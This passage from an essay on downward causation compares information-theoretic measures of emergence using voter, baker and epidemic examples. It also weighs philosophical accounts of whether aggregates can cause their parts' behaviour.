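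The increase in bits depends entirely on how the experimenter chooses the starting states. A uniform choice puts the system in the group of seven states seven times in eight in the detailed description, but only half the time in the coarse one. If we keep the odds at seven to one in both, the coarse description also has 0.54 bits, and the gain disappears. Rosas and colleagues make the related objection that a uniform choice can include transitions the system never makes in practice. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2023 survey, adds that the result depends on the method of coarse-graining.

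*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) revised the theory. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, explains that the revised version is based on two more basic quantities: how reliably a cause produces its effect and how much the effect depends on that particular cause. In its information-theoretic form, the new measure is the effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ of the number of states. The revised theory also tracks gains across several scales instead of picking a single best one.

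The revision changes the result for the voters who adopt the majority. Their eight combinations of votes lead to only two outcomes, all yes or all no, so the effective information is 1 bit. The majority by itself also has 1 bit, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory. The new measure rises from 0.33 for the individual votes to 1 for the majority.

Hoel argues that the new measure no longer needs a uniform choice of starting states to detect causal emergence. This holds in Dewhurst's example, where the measure rises from 0.18 to 0.54 even with the same odds at both scales. But the number of bits is the same at both scales, so the whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller maximum. The choice of starting states also still affects the size of the gain, since a uniform choice at each scale raises the coarse value to 1.

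Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, found cases of causal emergence with each of more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics and other fields. This is good evidence that causal emergence isn't specific to effective information. However, they used every measure to compare a system's detailed dynamics with its coarse-grained dynamics, so a high value for the majority doesn't show that the majority affects any particular voter.

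Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, use the same kind of intervention to measure the effect on a single component:

DCⱼ = EI(M→Mⱼ′) − Σᵢ EI(Mᵢ→Mⱼ′).

This is the effective information (EI) from all the components together to component j, minus the EI from each component separately. The experimenter sets every component independently, so the components share no information at the start and nothing is counted twice. The parity example again gives 1 bit.

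For voters who adopt the majority, the value is 0.43 bits whether or not they currently agree, because the measure depends on their rule and not on their current votes. For voters who copy one another, it is 0.06 bits. It is above zero because the chance that a voter changes her vote depends on both of the others, even though she looks at only one of them.

Yang and colleagues applied their broader method to a machine-learning model that forecasts air pollution, to see how conditions at some monitoring stations affect those at others. The results describe influences within the model, and these match influences in the atmosphere only if the model has learned the right mechanism. Using the method on macaques would be harder, because researchers would need to know how each animal would behave under every possible power structure, including ones that never occur.

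### Informational closure

An aggregate is informationally closed if the full details of the system's past would not improve a prediction of the aggregate's future. In symbols,

I(past of M; future of S) = I(past of S; future of S).

This is a strict version of the prediction criterion in Flack's conclusion, which requires the aggregate to be sufficient to predict the system's macroscopic dynamics.

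Among the voters who copy one another, the number of yes votes is closed. If there is one yes vote, there will be zero, one or two at the next step, each with a probability of one in three, no matter who cast it. But the majority is not closed. A two-to-one majority has a one-in-three chance of changing at the next step, while a unanimous one never changes, so knowing the exact count improves the prediction. An aggregate can therefore be closed even if no component responds to it, and one aggregate of the votes can be closed while another is not.

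*Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction* (Rosas, 2026) shows that symmetry can explain why closed aggregates exist. The voters are interchangeable: the rule stays the same if any of them swap places, so how the total changes can't depend on who voted yes. More generally, if the dynamics have a symmetry, grouping all the states that the symmetry can turn into one another gives a closed aggregate. A system with many symmetries can have a hierarchy of closed aggregates.

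Rosas applies this to a simulated epidemic in two communities of 120 and 40 people. People are interchangeable within their community but not across communities, so the number infected in each community is closed, but the total is not. A health agency that tracked every person would have to consider 2¹⁶⁰ possible states. Tracking only the two counts would reduce this to 4,961, and the agency could update its estimates exactly from imperfect tests.

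Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. Suppose each baker charges yesterday's average price plus or minus a fixed amount of her own. The bakers aren't interchangeable, but tomorrow's average still depends only on today's. So in groups such as the macaques, differences in fighting ability don't by themselves rule out closure, but nobody has shown that the macaques' distribution of power is closed.

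Closure can also hold trivially. Rosas points out that an aggregate that never changes is always closed. Hoel objects more broadly that closure shows only that a coarse-grained description is valid, not that it adds anything to the detailed one.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table compares the measures for the three voters. In the first two columns of results, coin tosses set the voters' starting votes. The last column covers many groups that have already reached consensus, half on yes and half on no.

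| Measure | Adopt the majority | Copy one another | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, majority and one next vote | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| Transfer entropy from the majority | 0.81 bits | 0.04 bits | 0 bits |
| Δ | 0.43 bits | −0.20 bits | −2 bits |
| DC, with random interventions | 0.43 bits | 0.06 bits | Same as before consensus |
| Is the majority closed? | Yes | No | Yes, trivially |

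The clearest disagreement is at full consensus. Flack's agreement criterion holds completely, and each vote shares as much information with the majority as it can. But a voter's own vote already reveals the majority, so the transfer entropy is 0 and there is no synergy. The voters may still be responding to the majority, though. If one of them changed her vote by mistake, a group that followed the majority would correct her at the next step.

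A real group could meet Flack's criteria without reaching this extreme. Suppose the three voters adopt the previous majority's choice, except for occasional independent mistakes.

| Mistakes per vote | Mutual information, majority and one next vote | Transfer entropy from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.28 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 1 in 20 | 0.71 bits | 0.16 bits |
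| 1 in 100 | 0.92 bits | 0.06 bits |

As the voters become more reliable, the mutual information keeps rising, while the transfer entropy rises slightly and then falls towards 0. A researcher who used only transfer entropy could therefore conclude that downward causation was weakening as the group came closer to meeting Flack's criteria. With one mistake in 100, the majority changes only about once in 3,400 steps, so a researcher studying a single group would also need a very long record. With one mistake in ten, Δ is already −0.48 bits. Sas and colleagues add back the shared information when they calculate Ψ. Doing the same for Δ raises it to 0.19 bits if we count the information that any one vote reveals as shared.

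Transfer entropy and synergy can also give different results. In a model of coupled random walkers, *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports that the transfer entropy between walkers rises as their coupling gets stronger, while Δ does not indicate downward causation. These results are compatible because two walkers can affect each other without the whole adding anything to those effects.

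The measures disagree because they measure different things. Transfer entropy measures how much the whole's past improves a prediction of a part based on the part's own past. Synergy measures the information that the whole gives but no single part does. Effective information shows at which scale random interventions have the most predictable results, and closure shows whether the whole can be predicted from its own history. None of these tests whether a component has an estimate of the aggregate, which is the basis of Flack's account.

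The simulated hearts therefore have downward flow but not even apparent downward causation in Flack's sense. Conversely, if only one baker in a town of 1,000 tunes her prices to the average, Flack's apparent form is present, but the transfer entropy averaged over all the bakers could be too small to detect. Δ suits this case better because it is the maximum over components, so one responsive baker can be enough to make it positive. To test for the effective form, researchers would need to count how many components respond to the whole. This requires a separate value for each component, which both transfer entropy and the measure of Yang and colleagues provide.

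Even if all the values were positive, they wouldn't show that the components tune, because all of these measures use the aggregate's actual value. A baker's response to a false report of the average price would count as noise, whereas an experiment like the one with false download counts could detect it.

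## Is effective downward causation really causation, and is it strong emergence?

When all ten bakers in the hypothetical town set their prices by the average, it seems natural to say that the average affects what they charge. But their prices fully determine the average, so one could also say that the bakers only affect one another. Which description is right depends on what counts as a cause.

### Kim's two objections

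Kim's circularity objection concerns a whole and its parts at the same moment. Suppose that today's average price makes a baker charge £3.20 today, and that her £3.20 helps to make today's average what it is. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, explain why this is a problem. Her price can contribute to the average only once she has set it, but she can't set it until the average has had its effect, so each would have to come before the other.

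Schmietendorf gives another version, which assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. In Sperry's eddy, the moving water causes the eddy and the eddy causes the water to move, so the water's motion would cause itself.

As with the macaques, both problems disappear if the effect takes time. Flack's account includes this delay, because components have to estimate the aggregate before they can respond to it.

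The delay doesn't answer Kim's exclusion argument. Kim developed it for the mind, asking how a thought can move a muscle if the state of the brain is already enough to move it. Applied to the bakers, it goes as follows:

1. Yesterday's state of the town, including every price and everything the bakers knew, was enough to bring about what a baker charges today.
2. An effect that already has a sufficient cause doesn't normally have a second, separate one.
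3. Yesterday's average is something separate from yesterday's state of the town.
4. Yesterday's average is therefore not a cause of what she charges today.

A simple equation shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose that a baker knows yesterday's average S and sets her price p′ by the rule

p′ = a + bS,

where a and b are constants. Since S is the sum of the n prices divided by n, we can also write

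p′ = a + (b/n) Σ p.

The second equation predicts exactly the same price without mentioning the average.

The physicist Sean Carroll (2011) makes a similar point about physics in the blog post *Downward Causation*. The equations for atoms and forces form a closed set, with as many equations as unknowns, so they are already enough to answer every question one can ask in terms of atoms. Adding a separate influence from a higher level would generally leave the equations with no consistent solution.

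Carroll doesn't conclude that higher levels are unreal. A gas can be described as a fluid or as a collection of molecules, and each description works in its own terms. People get confused when they mix levels of description, for example by asking what effect their feelings have on their protons. Carroll calls such questions "syntax errors", though he acknowledges that the subject is well outside his field.

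Saying that the average price moved the protons in a baker's hand would be a mixture of this kind. It is less clearly a mistake to say that she raised her price because the average had risen, since both are prices and she tracks the average herself. If she had the wrong figure, the second equation would fail, and we would need to know what she believed the average was to predict her price.

### Is the whole a separate cause?

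Bedau rejects the assumption that the whole is separate from its parts. In weak emergence, a macro cause is just the micro causes added up and followed through time, so it can't compete with them or break their laws. When a wave dislodges a grain of sand from a sandcastle, nobody thinks the wave and its water molecules are rival causes.

Mentioning the average can add to an explanation even if the average is nothing more than the prices. Bedau defends this kind of explanation by comparing two streams of gliders, the small travelling patterns in the Game of Life. An irregular mess of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, and a glider gun emits six more. Tracing every cell can explain either stream, but it leaves out the fact that many other arrangements of cells would have produced the second one, as long as they formed a gun that fires the same kind of glider. Similarly, if the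 bakers read the average from a shared list, they would respond in the same way to any set of prices with the same average.

Craver and Bechtel concede more to Kim. In their view, causes operate only within a level, and a whole is related to its parts by constitution: it consists of the parts and what they do. For example, when someone starts playing tennis, their muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals reaching the muscles, and those signals cause the increase, which is why the match seems to act on the cells. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of constitution and ordinary causation a "mechanistically mediated effect".

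The same analysis applies to the bakers. A rise in the average consists of some bakers charging more, and other bakers see those prices and respond, so every cause acts either between bakers or within one of them.

Craver and Bechtel also point out that causation usually goes one way. A virus causes spots, but the spots don't cause the infection. By contrast, any change in a whole is also a change in some of its parts, and a change in its working parts shows up in the whole. They accept "top-down causation" as shorthand when someone can describe the mechanism, and acknowledge that their arguments aren't decisive.

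In Flack's cases, one can always describe the mechanism in principle, because tuning works through the components' estimates. But a record of who responded to whom can leave out the fact that bakers who use the shared list respond the same way no matter which shops raised their prices.

### Causes that make a difference

That kind of fact is central to the philosopher Woodward's account of causation in *Downward Causation and Levels*. On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. X and Y have to be variables, which can take different values. A town isn't a variable, so Woodward agrees that wholes don't cause their parts. But a variable that describes a whole can affect a variable that describes a part.

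Woodward's main example is a nerve cell. The voltage across the cell's membrane affects how easily ions pass through channels in the membrane, and the flow of ions changes the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied this with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen level. The clamp stopped the channels from affecting the voltage, so Hodgkin and Huxley could see how the voltage affected the channels. Researchers can also alter the channels directly to test the opposite effect. Because they can test each direction separately, it is coherent to claim that the voltage and the channels affect each other.

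Woodward requires a cause and its effect to be "independently fixable", meaning that each can be set to any of its values whatever the value of the other. The town's average and the ten prices that determine it fail this condition, because the average can't be £3.50 if all ten bakers charge £3.00. But yesterday's average for nine shops and today's price at the tenth satisfy it. The causal claim therefore makes sense only if we leave out the component under study and add a time lag, the same steps that gave a clearer result in the mutual information test.

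A given value of the cause must also have the same effect however one brings it about. Suppose an experimenter raises the average price at the other nine shops by 20p in three different ways. The table shows how much a baker's estimate of that average rises, depending on where she gets her information.

| Change at the other nine shops | She watches two shops | She reads the full list |
|---|---|---|
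| All nine charge 20p more | 20p | 20p |
| One shop that she watches charges £1.80 more | 90p | 20p |
| One shop that she doesn't watch charges £1.80 more | 0p | 20p |

If the baker reads the full list of nine prices, only their average affects her price, so that average can be a cause of it. If she watches only two shops, the effect of a change in the nine-shop average depends on which prices changed. By Woodward's standard, the cause of her price is then the average of those two shops, not of all nine. Flack would still count this as apparent downward causation, because the baker is tuning her price to an estimate of the wider average.

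Effective downward causation is more plausibly causation by the aggregate than the apparent form is, but meeting Flack's five criteria doesn't guarantee it. Suppose all the bakers estimate the town's average price by watching the same two shops. Their estimates would agree, and the town might meet all five criteria. But a price change at any of the other eight shops would not affect anyone's estimate, so the town's average would still fail Woodward's condition.

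An aggregate can also meet Woodward's conditions without any tuning. If a voter copies one of the others at random, her chance of voting yes equals the share of yes votes among them, whoever cast them. That share makes a regular difference to her vote, although she never estimates it. Woodward doubts that these conditions are sufficient for downward causation, so he could still exclude this case. But the voltage in the nerve cell, which he does count as a cause, affects channels that don't estimate anything either.

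Woodward's defence of higher-level causes is modest. If only the average matters to the bakers, we lose nothing by explaining their behaviour in terms of the average, but a full list of prices would explain it equally well. Both the average and the individual prices can make a difference to what a baker charges, so we don't have to choose one as the cause. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, Butterfield (2011) similarly aims to show how higher-level laws and causes can "ride free" of reductions to lower levels.

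### Constraints and the slaving principle

Other philosophers question whether the parts' own laws are enough to determine what the parts do. Bishop (2006), in *Downward Causation in Fluid Convection*, uses the example of a fluid heated from below. Once the temperature difference between the bottom and top is large enough, the fluid starts to circulate in regular cells, and each small region moves with its cell.

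As Schmietendorf explains, supporters of this view think that the laws governing the parts allow a range of behaviour without determining which occurs, and that the larger structure helps determine this as a constraint. If so, the state of the parts was not a sufficient cause, and Kim's exclusion argument fails.

Supporters also hold that a convection cell affects the fluid at the same time as the fluid forms the cell. To avoid the objection that this is circular, they treat the cell as a "formal" cause, a structure that shapes events rather than an event that produces another event. Formal causes don't have to form chains in which A causes C by causing B.

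Schmietendorf finds this view less developed than its rivals. Nobody has yet worked out how formal causes fit with ordinary ones. Synergetics also assumes that its equations fully determine what the parts do, which leaves nothing for a larger structure to determine.

*Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* offers a definition that doesn't need such a gap, in which higher levels constrain lower ones by setting many of the initial and boundary conditions that the lower-level equations require anyway. But if the components themselves produce those conditions, a complete description of the components already includes them, and the exclusion argument applies again. Constraint accounts are also broader than Flack's, since a convection cell constrains the fluid even though no part of the fluid estimates anything.

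Haken's slaving principle raises the same question about causation. Schmietendorf uses a distinction by the philosopher Achim Stephan between two readings of the principle. In the descriptive reading, a few slow variables are enough to represent the whole system's behavior. In the causal reading, those variables stand for something that determines what the parts do. The causal reading needs a separate argument, however well the evidence supports the descriptive one.

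The two equations for the slow mode u and the fast mode s show what such an argument might look like. The formula s ≈ u²/γ only lets us calculate one mode from the other. We learn more by intervening, because halving u soon shrinks s, whereas doubling s barely changes u. By Woodward's standard, u is therefore a cause of s. But both modes are patterns across the whole system, so this doesn't yet show that the whole affects any single atom. To establish that, we would have to show that an atom responds the same way to a given strength of light however that strength comes about.

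Schmietendorf concludes that synergetics doesn't by itself show that order parameters have irreducible causal powers. She thinks the current debate tends to favour reductionist readings, such as Bedau's, but is far from settled.

### The aggregate or the estimate?

When Flack replies that the components do the causing, she is mainly answering a different objection, that a mere pattern can't be a cause. She also mentions a "turtles all the way down" problem with that objection, presumably because the components are patterns too. A monkey is a pattern of cells, and a cell is a pattern of molecules. If monkeys can be causes, the distribution of power can't be ruled out as a cause just because it is a pattern.

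Flack's reply is a large concession to Kim. A baker's estimate is a state of the baker, so when it leads her to change her price, the cause is inside her. Craver and Bechtel could accept this without accepting any causation between levels. The average itself is a cause only if changes in it lead to changes in her estimate.

There are therefore two causal links to test, one from the average to the estimate and one from the estimate to the price. Flack combines them in the single algorithm D, but experiments could separate them:

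- **Change the estimate but not the average.** If the experimenter gives the baker a false figure and she changes her price, the estimate affects the price. The false download counts in the music market tested this link.
- **Change the average but not the estimate.** The experimenter keeps reporting £3.00 while the real average rises. If the baker still changes her price, the average must be affecting her in some other way, perhaps because customers are leaving dearer shops for hers. That would be simple feedback.
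- **Change the average and report it correctly.** If her estimate and then her price follow, and the previous experiment found no other route, the average affects her price through the estimate.

In the last case, the average and the baker's estimate of it are both causes of her price, just as a light switch and the current it controls are both causes of the light. The average can be a cause even if the estimate is inaccurate. A baker who always guesses 50p too low still responds to the average, because her guess rises and falls with it. But if she relies on a misprint that never changes, only her estimate affects her price.

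A false report can't establish the link from the average to the estimate. It might not even be an example of downward causation as *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* defines it. That definition requires the affected parts to belong to the higher-level cause and excludes patterns imposed from outside, and a count invented by an experimenter seems to be one. If so, people's response to the count is evidence of how downward causation works in ordinary conditions, when the counts are true.

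Changing the average itself is harder because it requires changing some of the prices, and a baker who responds might be reacting to those particular prices. To find out, an experimenter could run five of the ten shops and use them to hold the average at £3.20, much as a voltage clamp holds a voltage constant. If one of the other bakers raised her price by 10p, the experimenter would lower each of her own five prices by 2p. She could then vary which of her shops were expensive without changing the average. Bakers who respond to particular shops would react to these changes, while bakers who respond only to the average would not.

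Separating the two links would be much harder in macaques. Woodward describes moving a low-ranking monkey to a less competitive troop, where he would rise in rank and his serotonin should increase. Giving a monkey a drug that raises serotonin can also raise his rank, so the influence goes both ways. Moving the monkey also changes his companions, and he would presumably notice his new rank, so the test wouldn't show whether his actual rank or his perception of it affected his serotonin. Repeating the test with many different troops would at least show whether the same rank has the same effect among different companions.

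Limited perception can strengthen the case that an aggregate is a cause. Woodward credits the philosopher William Wimsatt with the point that if an animal can detect only coarse features of its surroundings, those features are what affect its behaviour. Someone who runs from a tiger would run whatever the exact arrangement of the tiger's molecules. In the music market, participants saw how many people had downloaded a song but not who they were, so they could respond only to the total. Macaques can see which animals signal to which, so they might respond to those details rather than to the overall distribution of power.

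### Is it strong emergence?

In her 2017 paper, Flack describes weak and strong forms of downward causation but doesn't call either strong emergence. Widler and colleagues cite that paper when they equate apparent downward causation with "weak emergence" and effective downward causation with "strong emergence".

Effective downward causation can't be equated with strong emergence under the philosophers' definitions. Suppose a simulated population met all five of Flack's criteria. A researcher who knew the agents' rules, their starting states and the program's random numbers could work out every later opinion. She could then check whether the majority predicts what happens next, and repeat the run with small changes to test whether it is robust. She could see from the rules which agents use their estimates, and from the agents' memories whether those estimates agree. With enough runs, she could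 also calculate the mutual information.

Whether the population meets the criteria can therefore be deduced from facts about the agents, together with the random numbers. A strongly emergent property in Chalmers's sense can't be deduced even in principle, so effective downward causation in a simulation can't be strongly emergent in that sense. It isn't strongly emergent in Bedau's sense either, because the agents' powers together account for everything the majority does.

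Some groups that meet all five criteria aren't even weakly emergent. If three voters adopt the majority opinion, they agree after one step. The majority then predicts their votes and survives a single mistake, all three voters use it, and they agree about what it is. Across many such groups, the mutual information also rises, as the fifth criterion requires. But nobody needs a simulation to find the outcome, because the choice with at least two votes at the start always wins. Bedau calls such easily derived properties "resultant" rather than weakly emergent.

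The R pentomino is the reverse case. Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent, but no cell in the pattern estimates anything, so there isn't even apparent downward causation in Flack's sense. A system can therefore rank high on either Flack's scale or the philosophers' scale and low on the other.

Real animals might still have strongly emergent properties. If conscious experience is strongly emergent, for example, a monkey's estimate of power might involve it. But this could be as true of one monkey guessing poorly as of a whole group in agreement, so meeting the five criteria would not be evidence of strong emergence.

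### The case for the looser usage

Jochen Fromm connected strong emergence with downward causation before Widler and colleagues did. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that he explained strong emergence as an effect of downward causation in systems with three levels. In his account, a strongly emergent property at the middle level depends on the parts below it, but its causes come from the level above.

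The opinion model fits this description well, because Widler and colleagues attribute the alignment of its groups to opinion in the whole population. However, the same survey reports that Yurchenko questions whether links between levels are causes, and suggests they may be reasons or explanations.

Another usage of "strongly emergent" gives the looser label better support. Craver and Bechtel note that some philosophers apply the term to a property of a complex whole if one can't predict it from the parts in isolation or in simpler combinations. The parts and their interactions can still fully explain such a property.

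Suppose a baker charges the average of her rivals' prices. If she has no rivals, a researcher can't observe this rule. If she has one rival, the average, the median and the lowest price are all the same. With two rivals, the lowest price can differ from the average, but the median still equals the average. She needs at least three rivals before the researcher can tell all three rules apart. Someone who had only studied bakers alone and in pairs therefore couldn't predict how a town of ten would behave, even though the town's behaviour follows from the bakers' rules. In this sense, it is reasonable to call the town's behaviour strongly emergent.

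But this usage doesn't support limiting strong emergence to effective downward causation. If only one baker in the town follows the average price, the downward causation is only apparent, but a researcher who had studied bakers alone and in pairs still couldn't predict that baker's price. As more bakers follow the average, or estimate it more accurately, the town moves closer to effective downward causation without crossing a line between weak and strong emergence.

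A positive result on Rosas and colleagues' measure of downward causation isn't evidence of strong emergence in Bedau's sense, because their formal definition also covers the parity example, where A and B together fully account for the effect. Their informal description of downward causation as the "irreducible causal power" of collective properties over individual parts is confusing because it sounds like Bedau's definition of strong emergence.
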